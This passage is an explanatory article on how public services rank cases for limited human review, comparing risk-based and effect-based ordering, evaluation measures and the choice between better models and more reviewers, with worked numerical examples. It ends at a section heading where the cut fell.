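# Ranked lists for human review when staff are few, and when a risk score may act on its own

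## What is a ranked review list, and how does it differ from an automated decision?

A ranked review list sorts cases so that staff look first at the ones near the top. Tax authorities, child protection services, welfare offices and hospitals use these lists because they have more cases than their staff can examine. The order usually comes from a risk score, a number from a statistical model that estimates how likely a stated outcome is, such as a tax return being wrong or someone going back to jail within a year of leaving. The score determines where staff start, and a person then reads the case and decides what to do about it.

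A service can also let the same score trigger a letter, a phone call or a stopped payment before any person has judged the case. This is automated action, and when the action is a message, call, letter or visit, it is also automated contact. People often call either one an "automated decision", though data protection law has its own test for that term. A ranked review list can use the same model, but a person judges each case before the service acts on it.

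### Why services rank cases

Child protection agencies have to choose which reports to investigate. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, explain that US state laws set a low threshold for reporting a family to a hotline, and that teachers and healthcare workers may report every hint of maltreatment because they fear liability if they stay silent. Agencies investigate around half of the reports. A child in real danger may die if the agency passes over the case, while a needless investigation burdens a family and often stigmatises it.

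People sorted cases by priority long before statistical models existed. An online essay, *Triage and Artificial Intelligence*, traces the word "triage" to a French military surgeon of the 1790s, who gave priority to wounded soldiers who urgently needed treatment and could benefit from it. Those with lighter wounds waited, as did those whom treatment was unlikely to save. A service without a model still has to sort cases, because it can rarely examine every one carefully. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, point out that the realistic alternative to a predictive model is a set of hand-made priority categories or an official's own discretion.

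The surgeon's rule also shows why a case's score differs from its rank, which is its place among the other cases and depends on a rule for ordering them. *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution of Social Goods* (2024) applies two national proposals to the same risk scores for long-term unemployment. The Belgian rule puts the jobseekers with the highest risk first. The Austrian rule does this only for people between the 30th and 70th percentiles of risk and puts everyone else at the end, in random order. The jobseeker with the highest score therefore comes first on the Belgian list but is placed at random among those at the end of the Austrian list.

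The "stated outcome" also needs a careful reading. Hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used a predictive model since 2016 to help decide which reports about children to investigate. The county's web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes the score as an estimate of the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) gives a narrower definition, the probability of safety problems so significant that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years of the report. The model learns from court orders because databases record them much more completely than harm, and anyone reading the score has to remember the difference.

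### Ten thousand cases and 200 reviews

Suppose a service has 10,000 open cases, of which 100 are serious. The base rate, the share of cases in which the outcome occurs, is 1%. Staff can review 200 cases a week, which is their review capacity. If they sort the cases by score and review the top 200, the cut-off falls at rank 200, and the other 9,800 cases get no review that week.

If staff pulled 200 cases at random, about 1%, or 2 cases, would be serious. If they instead used a model whose top 200 contained 40 serious cases, its precision, the share of selected cases in which the outcome occurs, would be 40 out of 200, or 20%. Its recall, the share of all true cases that the selection catches, would be 40 out of 100, or 40%. The other 60 serious cases would fall below the cut-off.

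| | Random 200 | Model's top 200 | Best possible 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious cases found | about 2 | 40 | 100 |
| False alarms | about 198 | 160 | 100 |
| Precision | 1% | 20% | 50% |
| Recall | 2% | 40% | 100% |
| Serious cases missed | about 98 | 60 | 0 |

A precision of 20% sounds poor, since four out of five selected cases are false alarms. But only 100 serious cases exist, so even a faultless ranking could not get above 50% on a list of 200. The fairer comparison is with the random draw, and there the model finds 20 times as many serious cases for the same number of reviews. In *Intervention Efficiency and Perturbation Validation Framework* (2025) this ratio has the name "intervention efficiency", and it depends on nothing but precision, recall, the base rate and the share of cases that capacity covers. For a list that exactly fills capacity, two short divisions give the same answer:

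- precision ÷ base rate = 20% ÷ 1% = 20
- recall ÷ share of cases reviewed = 40% ÷ 2% = 20

Precision and recall therefore rise and fall together as long as the length of the list stays fixed. They trade off only when the length changes. If staff also review the next 200 cases, they will probably find some of the missing 60, which raises recall, but serious cases will usually be less common in that group, so precision will fall.

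A real list shows how much the base rate matters when comparing figures. Rodolfa, Yoder and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach*, built a model for Johnson County, Kansas, that estimates who will return to jail within a year. In a test on past data, 82 of the 100 people it ranked highest did return. This is four times the precision of the invented model above. Yet the list was only 4.8 times as precise as a random pick, because about 17% of the whole group returned to jail. At that base rate, even a perfect list would be less than six times as precise as a random pick. The return rate fell steadily down the ranking, from 46% in the top twentieth of the group to 2% in the bottom twentieth, so a longer list would have been less precise.

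*Triage and Artificial Intelligence* warns that accuracy, the share of cases a model classifies correctly, is a bad guide when the outcome is rare. A model that labelled all 10,000 cases "not serious" would be right 99% of the time but would find none of the serious ones. If the model in the example labels only its top 200 cases "serious", it makes 160 errors above the cut-off and 60 below it. Its accuracy is 97.8%, lower than that of the model that labels every case "not serious", even though it finds 40 of the 100 serious cases.

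The effect of the 160 false alarms depends on whether staff review them before the system acts on them. If each review takes half an hour, staff spend 100 hours a week on the list, 80 of them on cases that turn out not to be serious. That is a lot of time for a small team, but with a random list they would need about 50 hours to find one serious case, compared with two and a half hours using the model. If reviewers work from the file and recognise the false alarms, the 160 people need never know that the system flagged them.

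If the service instead sends a letter automatically to everyone in the top 200, it saves the 100 hours of review, but 160 people get a letter they should not have had. These are the same errors as before, but they now affect the public instead of taking up staff time. The harm depends on the letter, since an unneeded offer of help is a nuisance but an unfounded accusation of fraud is much worse. The 60 missed cases are missed either way, because reviewers who see only the top 200 can remove false alarms but cannot find cases outside that list.

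### Five designs, by how much the score settles

Liu and colleagues treat a prediction as decision support, separate from the final decision. The score informs an official, who is free to act on it or not. Services differ in how much they leave to the official, and some systems leave nothing. At least five designs are in use, and in each the score determines more of the decision than in the one before.

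1. The score orders a queue that everyone eventually leaves.
2. The score orders a queue whose lower part staff never reach.
3. Staff see the score beside every case.
4. The score sets a default that staff may override.
5. The score triggers the action.

The US Social Security Administration runs a queue of the first kind for disability benefits. According to SSA's *Quick Disability Determinations (QDD)*, a computer model screens new applications for those where approval is highly likely and the medical evidence is readily available. A high score is good for the applicant, so "risk score" is an odd name for it. Staff review the selected applications first and can approve some of them in days instead of months. Applicants the model does not select still get a decision through the ordinary process. In the 10,000-case example, staff would get through the whole list in 50 weeks if no new cases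 arrived, so the score would affect only how long each case waits.

When new cases arrive faster than staff can review them, a list that only set the order of review can begin to determine who gets reviewed at all, even if the software hasn't changed. If 300 cases come in each week and staff review 200, always starting from the top, they never reach the bottom of the list. In Johnson County, about 8,000 residents at any given time have both a recent stay in jail and some history of mental health needs, which makes them eligible for outreach from the county's mobile crisis team. The team can contact 100 people a month, so it would need more than six years to reach everyone who is eligible today.

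The cut-off on a ranked list decides something about everyone below it before a member of staff picks up the phone. In Johnson County, the person at rank 3,000 gets no outreach, though no official has to refuse it, and no reviewer can correct the ranking because none has opened the file. In the example, 9,800 cases are in this position each week, and 60 of them are serious. Waiting and neglect at the bottom of a list are harms in their own right, even when no letter records them.

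A cut-off can also spare the people below it. Between 2017 and 2021, officials in Rotterdam ranked every benefit recipient in the city, around 30,000 people, by a risk score between 0 and 1, and referred the top 10% for investigation, according to the newsroom Lighthouse Reports. The arithmetic is the same as in Kansas, but there it was worse to be below the cut-off, so nobody can tell from the design alone which side is worse.

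The third design may have no list at all. Haim and Vaithianathan studied a large county in the western United States where a supervisor and up to three caseworkers meet to discuss reports of child abuse and neglect. A model gives each report a score from 1 to 20, which the team can weigh with other information. Because of a technical limit in the county's software, only the morning sessions could display the score. The model uses the family's past records but not the facts in the new report, so the team has important information that the score leaves out. The team discusses every report it receives, whatever the score, and in that sense a low score decides less here than in the second design. This design comes later in the order because the score can influence the judgement of the case itself, whereas in the earlier designs it affected only the timing or chance of a review.

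Allegheny County goes further for some reports by preselecting a decision. When the score is between 18 and 20 and a child under 16 lives in the household, the screener sees the label "high-risk protocol" instead of a number, and the software preselects "screen in", which means an investigation. It preselects "screen out" when the score is between 1 and 12 and all the children are 7 or older. For the remaining reports, the screener sees only the score, as in the third design. Supervisors can override either default, and the Department of Human Services says they do so regularly. Still, someone who disagrees with a default has to act to change it, whereas a score alone leads to nothing until someone makes a decision.

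The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax authority, uses the fifth design. GAO's *IRS Audit Selection Processes for Returns Claiming Refundable Credits* (2024), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, describes the Dependent Database, an automated system that uses risk scores, among other things, to flag returns for audit. According to the IRS manual, a separate program, Automated Correspondence Exam, "fully automates the initiation, aging and closing" of certain audits, with little or no work by an examiner until the taxpayer replies. If this program processes a return that the Dependent Database has flagged, an audit can begin before any employee has read the return, though an employee may join the case later.

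Many real systems mix these designs, so it is safer to classify each step than the whole system. *Triage and Artificial Intelligence* suggests that a tax authority could automatically refer the very highest scores to audit and have people review the tier below, which would combine the fifth design and the second on a single list. When the IRS checks for identity theft, for example, it generally holds the refund on any return its filters select, according to TIGTA's *The IRS Continues to Improve the Detection and Prevention of Individual Identity Theft* (2026), an audit by the Treasury's inspector general for tax. The agency then looks for data to confirm that the return is genuine, and writes to the taxpayer only if that does not settle the matter. In 2024 and most of 2025, it cleared 955,000 selected returns without a letter and sent about 6.5 million notices asking people to verify their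 identity. IRS managers told the auditors that most taxpayers do this online, so it is quite possible for the IRS to hold a refund, send a letter and release the refund without any employee looking at the return.

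## In what order should cases be reviewed when only some can be?

Suppose a service has time to review at most *k* of its open cases this week. Let *v* stand for the value of reviewing a case, meaning the good that staff can expect to do by opening the file, less any harm the review itself causes. The service then has to solve this problem:

- choose a set of no more than *k* cases so that the sum of their *v* is as large as possible

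If every review takes the same time, staff can get the highest total value by sorting the cases from highest to lowest *v* and reviewing the first *k*. Any other set of *k* cases leaves out a case from the top of the list and includes one from further down, and swapping the two never lowers the total. Nobody knows in advance what a given review will achieve, but staff can sort by expected value instead. This gives the highest total on average because the expected total is the sum of the expected values.

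Capacity therefore determines the cut-off. If illness leaves a team with time for 150 reviews instead of 200, the cut-off rises from the value of the 200th case to that of the 150th. A service that picks a score in advance, say 0.7, and reviews everything above it will have too many cases in some weeks and too few in others. The only cut-off that does not depend on capacity is a value of zero. Staff should leave a case alone if a review would probably do more harm than good, even when they have time.

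This rule can fail for real caseloads in two ways. Reviewing one case may change the value of reviewing another, as when two reports concern the same household. Staff may also be able to review a skipped case the following week. If so, *v* should measure what the person loses by waiting, so a serious but stable case can reasonably come after a milder one that is getting worse fast.

### When some reviews take longer than others

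If one review takes ten minutes and another takes a day, sorting by value alone can fill the week with a few long cases. The usual remedy is to divide each case's value by the hours it needs and sort by the result. This works well, but not perfectly, because half a review does not usually give half the benefit.

Suppose a reviewer has eight hours. Case A needs five hours and is worth 11 points, while cases B and C need four hours each and are worth 8 points each. A has the highest value per hour, 2.2 points against 2.0, so the reviewer starts with A. That leaves three hours, which is too little for B or C, so the reviewer earns only 11 points. Reviewing B and C instead would have taken all eight hours and earned 16.

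Computer scientists call this the 0-1 knapsack problem, because each case is either reviewed in full or not at all. If staff could split cases, ranking by value per hour would give the best possible selection, and only the case at the cut-off would need splitting. Without splitting, the ranking therefore always falls short of the best selection by less than the value of the first case that does not fit. That loss can be large for one reviewer with one day. For a team with 100 hours a week whose longest review takes two hours, it is at most about 2% of the total value, and probably less than the error in anyone's estimates of value and time. Software can find the exact answer for a list of ordinary length, but a team gains little from it if staff can start a review on Friday and finish it on Monday.

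### Risk and the good a review can do

Most ranked lists are sorted by risk rather than by *v*, on the assumption that staff can do the most good in the cases most likely to go wrong. For example, an advice team might have time to call only two of four tenants who may face eviction.

| Tenant | Risk of eviction without a call | Share of those evictions a call prevents | Evictions prevented per 100 such calls | Order by risk | Order by value |
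|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: court order already granted | 80% | 10% | 8 | 1 | 3 |
| B: has not claimed a housing benefit | 60% | 50% | 30 | 2 | 2 |
| C: rent went to the wrong account | 40% | 90% | 36 | 3 | 1 |
| D: one late payment | 20% | 20% | 4 | 4 | 4 |

With two calls and the same risk model, a team that follows the risk order calls A and B and prevents 0.38 evictions on average, while a team that follows the value order calls C and B and prevents 0.66. If C's problem takes three hours to sort out and B's takes one, B moves to the top, because its value per hour is 30 and C's is 12.

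Liu and colleagues express the distinction in causal inference notation. Let Y(0) be a person's outcome if the service does nothing and Y(1) the outcome if it steps in. Predictive targeting ranks people by baseline risk, the expected value of Y(0). Interventional targeting ranks them by the effect of stepping in, the expected difference between Y(1) and Y(0). If the budget covers a tenth of the population, the service does the most good by choosing the tenth with the largest expected effect, and a risk score estimates only Y(0), one of the two values needed to calculate that effect.

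The two orders agree when the service's action prevents the same share of harm in every case. If a call halved each of the four tenants' risk of eviction, every number in the value column would be half the one in the risk column, and the order would be the same. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a borrowed parable about an umbrella. It keeps its owner dry whenever it rains, so the owner needs only a forecast of rain. They suggest that a Los Angeles programme that uses predictions to offer cash to people at risk of homelessness may come close to this case, if the cash works so well that differences between people hardly matter.

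Ranking people by risk can work worse than choosing them at random if those at highest risk respond least to help. In 2017 the City University of New York and the non-profit ideas42 ran an experiment with about 25,000 community-college students, half of whom, chosen at random, received texts and emails reminding them to renew their applications for federal financial aid. The reminders raised the share who filed by the priority deadline from 37% to 43%. Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, used the results to estimate what would have happened if the university had reminded only half of the students and chosen that half in different ways. Reminding a random half would have produced half the benefit of reminding everyone. Reminding the half least likely to file on their own, who would have come first on an ordinary risk list, would have produced less than a third.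 Choosing the half with the largest estimated effect from the reminder would have produced about 68%.

Most of the students at the top of the risk list were too far from filing for a reminder to change much. Students who had dropped out by the time the messages went out, for example, responded less than those still enrolled. Students who were almost certain to file had little room to improve. If a reminder multiplies every student's odds of filing by 1.35, a 50% chance rises to about 57%, but a 5% chance rises only to 6.6% and a 95% chance only to 96.2%. Athey and colleagues built a simple model that assumed a reminder changes every student's odds by the same factor. It put students with middling chances first and captured about 75% of the full benefit. This was more than the flexible machine-learning method that estimated each effect directly, because individual effects were small and hard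 to measure.

Liu and colleagues describe a similar mismatch in a US programme that scored people claiming unemployment benefit from 1 to 20 and required those with high scores to attend employment services. The score predicted how long someone would stay on benefit better than earlier models did. But a 2003 study found that this prediction was generally unrelated to how much the services helped. The ranking was therefore probably not much better than a lottery at directing the services to the people they would help most.

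Workplace inspections are a counter-example. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, studied a programme in which the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, assigned some inspections at random. On average, an inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9%. The researchers estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where inspections would prevent the most, and that inspecting those with the most expected injuries would have prevented nearly as many. A likely reason is that the same percentage reduction prevents more injuries at workplaces that have more of them.

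Even there, OSHA could have chosen a better measure of risk. In The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, the same researchers explain that OSHA tends to favour workplaces with bad injury records, which are not always the most dangerous by the time an inspector arrives. OSHA could have achieved most of the gain with a good forecast of present risk.

Risk is sometimes a good guide to the value of intervening and sometimes worse than a random draw, and a service cannot tell which from its risk model. Athey and colleagues point out that before the experiment, it seemed plausible to remind either the least likely or the most likely filers first. Effects are also harder to estimate than risks, because nobody sees the same person both with and without the intervention. The surest way to learn what works is to assign some reviews or contacts at random, as OSHA did,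 and compare the results. Without a trial, staff can still consider what a review could change for each type of case. Reviewers may also judge this once they open a file.

### Should the neediest come first anyway?

A service may have good reasons to put the people at greatest risk first, even when it could prevent more harm by helping others first. Liu and colleagues note that this fits common ideas about who deserves help, and that someone facing years of unemployment may have a stronger claim to a course than someone who would benefit slightly more from it. In the invented example, tenant A is in the worst position of the four, and some people would think it wrong to pass A over just because the case is difficult.

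A service can build this view into *v* by multiplying each person's expected benefit by a weight that is larger for people who are worse off, and then sort as before. But the weight needed to justify ranking purely by need may be extreme. In *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025) used data on a charity's cash transfers in Kenya to compare choosing the poorest households with choosing those on which the money would have the most effect. They conclude that choosing on poverty alone was unattractive there unless the planner had an extreme preference for redistribution.

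Ranking by effect also changes who gets selected. Liu and colleagues examined data from Cook County, Illinois, which once used risk thresholds to recommend supervised release (mostly electronic monitoring) for people awaiting trial. The estimated effect on missed court dates was larger on average for white non-Hispanic defendants than for Black and white Hispanic defendants, so a list sorted by effect would probably have had a different racial make-up from one sorted by risk. They do not say which list the county should have used, but they argue that officials who think higher-risk people warrant more scrutiny should defend this as a moral position and not assume that it is also the efficient choice.

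### Two lists that find the same errors

The difference between risk and value can be invisible in the usual measures of a list. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, show this with answers from language models instead of people's cases. Their problem has the same form, since an AI assistant may produce more answers than staff can check before users see them. They compare a list sorted only by the estimated risk that an answer is wrong with one sorted by a broader score:

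- review value = risk of being wrong × ease of correction × severity ÷ cost of review

An error scores higher on ease of correction when the evidence clearly shows what is wrong and there is one obvious fix. A wrong number that the source table contradicts scores 1, the maximum. An answer that stretches a finding beyond the evidence scores only 0.09, because a reviewer may see that it goes too far without knowing what it should say instead. Both lists use the same risk estimates, and the main test assumes that every review takes the same effort.

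The researchers built 720 answers from two public collections of questions, one on company finances and one on scientific claims. Half were correct, and half contained planted errors. For each list, the researchers allowed 20% of the answers, or 144, to be reviewed. They measured the share of all wrong answers that no one reviewed and the share that remained wrong after review. A reviewed answer counted as repaired only if a fixed rule could correct it from the evidence.

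| Order of review | Wrong answers nobody reviewed | Wrong answers left unrepaired |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 80.0% | 91.1% |
| By risk | 60.5% | 88.1% |
| By review value | 60.0% | 71.6% |
| Best possible | 60.0% | 60.0% |

The first measure barely changes because it has little room to. With 360 wrong answers and 144 reviews, at least 216 wrong answers, or 60%, must go unreviewed. Nearly every answer on both lists was wrong, so a manager who looked only at precision would have called the lists equally good. But the review-value list contained about 102 answers that a reviewer could repair by rule, compared with about 43 on the risk list.

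The review-value list picked up nearly all the wrong numbers but, in one detailed run, none of the 60 answers that overstated their evidence. When errors were weighted by severity, it left 67% of the total weight unreviewed, compared with 55% for the risk list. The scoring formula included severity, but in many cases ease of correction outweighed it. A service that used the same formula could put quick fixes at the top of its list and leave serious cases that are hard to correct at the bottom.

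The size of the gain also depends on numbers the researchers set by hand. They gave each type of error an ease-of-correction score, and the type also largely determined whether an error counted as repairable, which made it easier for their rule to succeed. When they raised both components of the ease score by 0.2 for every type, the advantage disappeared: their rule left 88.8% of wrong answers unrepaired, compared with 88.1% for the risk list. Smaller random changes usually didn't remove the advantage. Park and colleagues do not claim that human reviewers would repair the same errors, and the test cannot show how large the gain would be in a benefits office or a hospital.

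### Finding the error as well as the case

That test assumed every review took the same effort, but in casework the effort varies a great deal, and much of it is spent searching for the problem. A high risk score may lead a reviewer to the right file without showing where in the file the problem is. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated what would happen if software also pointed to the specific error.

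SNAP is the US food-assistance programme. Under a 2025 law, from October 2027 states will have to pay part of the cost of benefits if their payment error rate is 6% or higher. This rate is overpayments plus underpayments as a share of all benefits. States can lower it by having experienced staff check cases before the first payment goes out, but they cannot check every case.

The simulation uses federal quality-control records, for which auditors re-examine a random sample of cases in each state and note every error and its cause. Chohlas-Wood trained a risk model on records from the fiscal years 2022 and 2023, then used the 2024 records from 48 states and the District of Columbia to compare three ways of spending reviewers' time. In the first, reviewers take cases in order of risk and check the same categories in each, such as earned income or housing costs. In the second, an AI system compares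 the documents in every file with what the caseworker entered, and reviewers check only the discrepancies it flags. The third combines the two. The main assumptions were these:

| | Ordinary check of one category | Check of one AI flag |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time | 10 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Chance of correcting a real error | 50% | 80% |
| Errors it can reach | all errors in that category | only errors visible in the file |

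The AI system flags 80% of the errors it could detect, and one flag in five is a false alarm. A reviewer can check 12 flags an hour, which on these assumptions corrects about 7.7 errors (12 × 0.8 × 0.8). The same reviewer can make six ordinary checks an hour, and only three would succeed even if every check covered a category with an error in it.

However, flags cannot reveal income that an applicant never mentioned, and the risk score helps with this. In the combined method, reviewers first check all the flags, starting with those in the riskiest cases. They then make ordinary checks on the cases without flags, again in order of risk. They do not search the flagged cases any further.

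Of the 49 jurisdictions, 27 started with an error rate of at least 6%. The combined method brought 26 of them below that level, compared with 25 for risk order alone and 19 for flags alone. In the 25 jurisdictions where both the combined method and risk order succeeded, risk order took about seven times as much reviewer time at the median. The combined method took less time in 22 of them.

A better risk model only narrowed this gap. Chohlas-Wood tried a hypothetical score that identified exactly which cases contained an error, but not where the error was or how large. Reviewing in risk order still cost three times as much as the combined method. In five states, flags alone were cheaper than the combined method, because reviewers using them began with the categories that had cost the state the most. The risk model estimated only whether a case contained an error, so it could rank a case with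 a $60 mistake above one with a $600 mistake.

The sevenfold cost difference is probably too large. Chohlas-Wood simulated the AI system's flags by taking the recorded errors, dropping some at random and adding false ones, and nobody yet knows whether a real system would detect 80% of the visible errors. The assumed time for an ordinary check also looks long. Chohlas-Wood cites a state where experienced staff checked both earned and unearned income in under five minutes per case, but the simulation allows 20 minutes for those two categories. Halving the time for ordinary checks reduced the cost ratio to 3.5, and at that state's speed it might fall below two. The costs also leave out building the AI system and any delay to applicants while staff look into false flags. The finding that the combined method is cheaper is more secure, since it held in most places under every set of assumptions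 in the study.

### Which measure picks the right model?

People usually compare risk models by their AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen true case than to a randomly chosen other case. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. AUC averages performance over all possible cut-offs, so nobody has to choose one. This is convenient, but it is a weakness on a ranked review list, because capacity has already fixed the cut-off and most of the average comes from parts of the list that staff will never read.

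The service in the earlier example has 10,000 cases, of which 100 are serious, and can review 200. Model A, from the same example, places 40 serious cases in its top 200, and we assume the other 60 are spread evenly over the rest of the list. Model B places only 10 serious cases in its top 200 but spreads the remaining 90 evenly between ranks 201 and 2,000.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.69 | 0.90 |
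| Serious cases in the top 200 | 40 | 10 |
| Precision in the top 200 | 20% | 5% |
| Serious cases in the top 2,000 | about 51 | 100 |

A service that chose by AUC would pick Model B, which is far better at separating serious cases from the rest, but its staff would then find 10 serious cases a week instead of 40. Model B is better only if the service can review about 900 cases, so the best choice depends on capacity as well as on the data. Precision within the top *k* takes capacity into account because it counts only the cases that staff will review.

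Chan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions*, found that ranking two real models by AUC put them in the wrong order. Their simulation used records from eight New York hospitals, where alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, go to a physician assistant who can check only a limited number of patients per shift. When each model used its own best cut-off, the one with an AUC of 0.806 led to timely treatment for up to 22.8% more patients than the one with an AUC of 0.826.

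In this hospital system, however, the part of the ranking that mattered was below the very top. The assistant also checks patients whom colleagues mention, first come, first served, so if the system alerts for only a handful of patients, those mentioned by colleagues take up most of the places. Chan and colleagues therefore give no weight to cut-offs so strict that the hospital would never use them. Precision in the top *k* is the right measure when staff work down the list themselves, but where people or colleagues can also ask for a place, the service has to model who will ask.

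Some models produce only a yes or a no, and may flag fewer cases than staff can review. *Intervention Efficiency and Perturbation Validation Framework* assumes that staff fill the remaining places at random. If such a model flags 100 of the 10,000 cases and 30 of them are serious, a team with 200 reviews will find those 30 and, on average, 0.7 more among the 100 cases it draws at random. The model's precision on the flagged cases is 30%, better than model A's 20%, but the team would have found 40 serious cases with model A, so a fair comparison has to cover all 200 reviews.

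Precision in the top *k* has weaknesses too. It counts every true case equally, so where cases differ in severity or in what staff can do about them, a service should add up the expected value of the top *k* instead. It also rests on few cases. If 40 of 200 cases are serious, the measured precision is 20%, but chance alone could put it anywhere from about 14% to 26%, so two models a few points apart may be equally good. *Intervention Efficiency and Perturbation Validation Framework* suggests testing each model on many copies of the validation data, each with small random changes to the inputs, and choosing one that still does well on the less favourable copies, for instance by comparing the models' 25th-percentile scores.

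## Is it better to improve the model or to add reviewers?

A service that wants to find more of its serious cases can pay for a better model, usually by collecting or linking more data, so that the same number of reviews finds more of them. Or it can hire more reviewers and go further down the list it already has.

### Ten more cases, found two ways

In the example with 10,000 cases, 100 of them serious, staff review the top 200 and find 40 serious cases. If a better model raised precision in the top 200 from 20% to 25%, they would find 50. If staff instead kept the present model and reviewed the top 300, they would also find 50, assuming 10% of the cases at ranks 201 to 300 are serious.

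| | Now | Better model | 100 more reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews per week | 200 | 200 | 300 |
| Serious cases found | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| False alarms | 160 | 150 | 250 |
| Precision | 20% | 25% | 17% |
| Staff hours per week | 100 | 100 | 150 |

The extra reviews lower precision, as a longer list usually does, but both options find the same number of serious cases, so the choice depends largely on cost. At half an hour each, 100 reviews take 50 hours a week, a little more than one full-time job. If an hour of staff time costs $40, that comes to $104,000 a year. Suppose improving the model requires a new data source that costs $150,000 to link and $30,000 a year to maintain. If the link stays useful for three years, it costs an average of $80,000 a year, which is less than the extra reviews. If the records change so often that the team has to redo the work every year, it costs $180,000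 a year, and adding reviewers is cheaper.

The 10% figure is probably the weakest assumption here. If the 60 missed cases were spread evenly across the other 9,800, the next 100 reviews would find fewer than one of them, and hiring reviewers would not be worthwhile at any plausible wage. A service can test the figure before hiring anyone by having existing staff review a random sample from just below the cut-off for a few weeks. The five-point gain in precision is harder to test, because the team usually has to obtain the new data before it can see whether the data help.

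Other assumptions could also reverse the result. New reviewers may take months to become as good as the current ones, and the ten cases they find further down the list may be less severe than the ten a better model would find. The extra reviews bring 90 more false alarms, while the better model removes 10. This difference matters most if a review means visiting a family. Neither option is useful unless someone can help the ten people it finds.

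### The prediction-access ratio

Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, put this comparison in a general form. They consider an agency that wants to find the worst-off people in a population, such as those who will stay unemployed longest. The quantity it maximises, *V*, is the share of the worst-off whom staff screen, which is the same thing as recall. It depends on three numbers:

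- α, the share of the population that staff can screen (review capacity)
- β, the share of the population that counts as worst-off (the base rate)
- R², the share of the variation in outcomes that the model's predictions explain, from 0 for a useless model to 1 for a perfect one

The prediction-access ratio, or PAR, which Perdomo (2023) introduced in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, divides the gain from more capacity by the gain from better prediction:

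- PAR = [V(α + Δα, β, R²) − V(α, β, R²)] ÷ [V(α, β, R² + ΔR²) − V(α, β, R²)]

Here Δα is the increase in capacity and ΔR² is the increase in R². The agency should add capacity if the cost of Δα divided by the cost of ΔR² is less than the PAR, and otherwise improve the model. With a PAR of 3, for example, it should add capacity as long as that costs less than three times as much as the improvement in prediction.

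To analyze the ratio, the researchers assume that outcomes and prediction errors both follow bell curves. Adding capacity then helps much more than improving the model when the agency can screen far fewer people than are in need. Even a middling model places mostly true cases at the very top of the list, so each extra review is likely to find another one, while a better model has few false alarms left to remove. A small increase in capacity also helps more than an equal improvement in the model when R² is between 0.15 and 0.85, the worst-off make up between 3% and 50% of the population, and the agency can screen no more people than are in that group.

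Improving the model helps more than adding reviewers when R² is close to 0 or close to 1, so Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues call prediction "a first and last-mile effort". When R² is close to 0, the list is almost random and the first useful data improve it greatly. Removing the last few errors when R² is close to 1 brings recall close to 100% if capacity just matches the number of people in need.

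A ratio above 1 does not by itself show that adding reviewers is better, because it compares one percentage point of capacity with one percentage point of R², and the two steps have no natural equivalence. In the 10,000-case example, a point of capacity is 100 reviews, 50% more than staff do now. Under the bell-curve formula, a model that places 40 of the 100 serious cases in its top 200 has an R² of about 0.5. The next 100 reviews would find about nine more serious cases, close to the ten assumed above, while raising R² by one point would find about 0.9 more, so the PAR is about 10. To find ten more cases by improving the model alone, the service would have to raise R² from about 0.5 to 0.6, and models that predict people's life outcomes rarely come near either figure.

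### German jobseekers and Ethiopian households

Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues tested their theory on German administrative records of 274,515 jobseekers. They trained a model on unemployment spells that began in 2010 and 2011 to predict how long a newly registered jobseeker would stay unemployed, then tested it on spells that began in 2015. The model used 80 variables, but its R² was 0.15, which is typical for predictions of this kind.

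About 15% of the spells lasted more than a year, the German definition of long-term unemployment. An agency that screened the 10% of jobseekers with the longest predicted spells would have caught 28% of the long-term cases, and one that screened 25% would have caught 56%. To catch three quarters, it would have had to screen about 40% of jobseekers.

The researchers then compared adding ten points of capacity with adding ten points of R². They simulated the better model by shrinking every prediction error by the same proportion, about 6% at this R². Extra capacity did more good over a wide range of starting capacities, especially small ones. When they replaced the model with random selection, improving prediction did more good than adding capacity once the agency could screen at least 10% of jobseekers, as the theory predicts for an R² near 0.

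They also tried a much simpler model, a four-level decision tree that fits on one sheet of paper. Its R² was about 0.05 lower, and the share of the worst-off it found fell by between 1% and 8%. An agency could make up that loss with some extra screening, and caseworkers would be able to see how the tree reached its result.

However, real improvements rarely shrink every error equally. In a follow-up, *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026) grouped German jobseekers' data by source. Records of past dealings with the employment agency provided most of the gain from prediction. Whether better data are worth buying therefore depends on which data the agency already has.

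The same work shows that the answer can depend on how success is defined. The researchers simulated a cash-transfer programme using a survey of 4,694 Ethiopian households. A short poverty survey cost $13 per household and a transfer cost $100. The programme started with survey data on 20% of households and enough money to pay 5%. When success was measured by the number of poor households reached, paying another 1% of households did far more good than surveying another 1%, but cost about eight times as much. These differences cancelled out, so the best plan was to expand both together. When the measure gave more weight to the very poorest, the best plan spent much of the early money on surveys, because it mattered which poor households the programme reached.

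Neither measure counts the harm of screening someone unnecessarily. Perdomo limits the original results to cases where the agency provides something beneficial, and notes that when an intervention can hurt, predictions are also useful for ruling people out. On a list for fraud investigations, extra reviews subject more innocent people to investigation while a better model spares them, so the ratio would overstate the case for adding reviewers.

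### Paying to check instead of trusting the score

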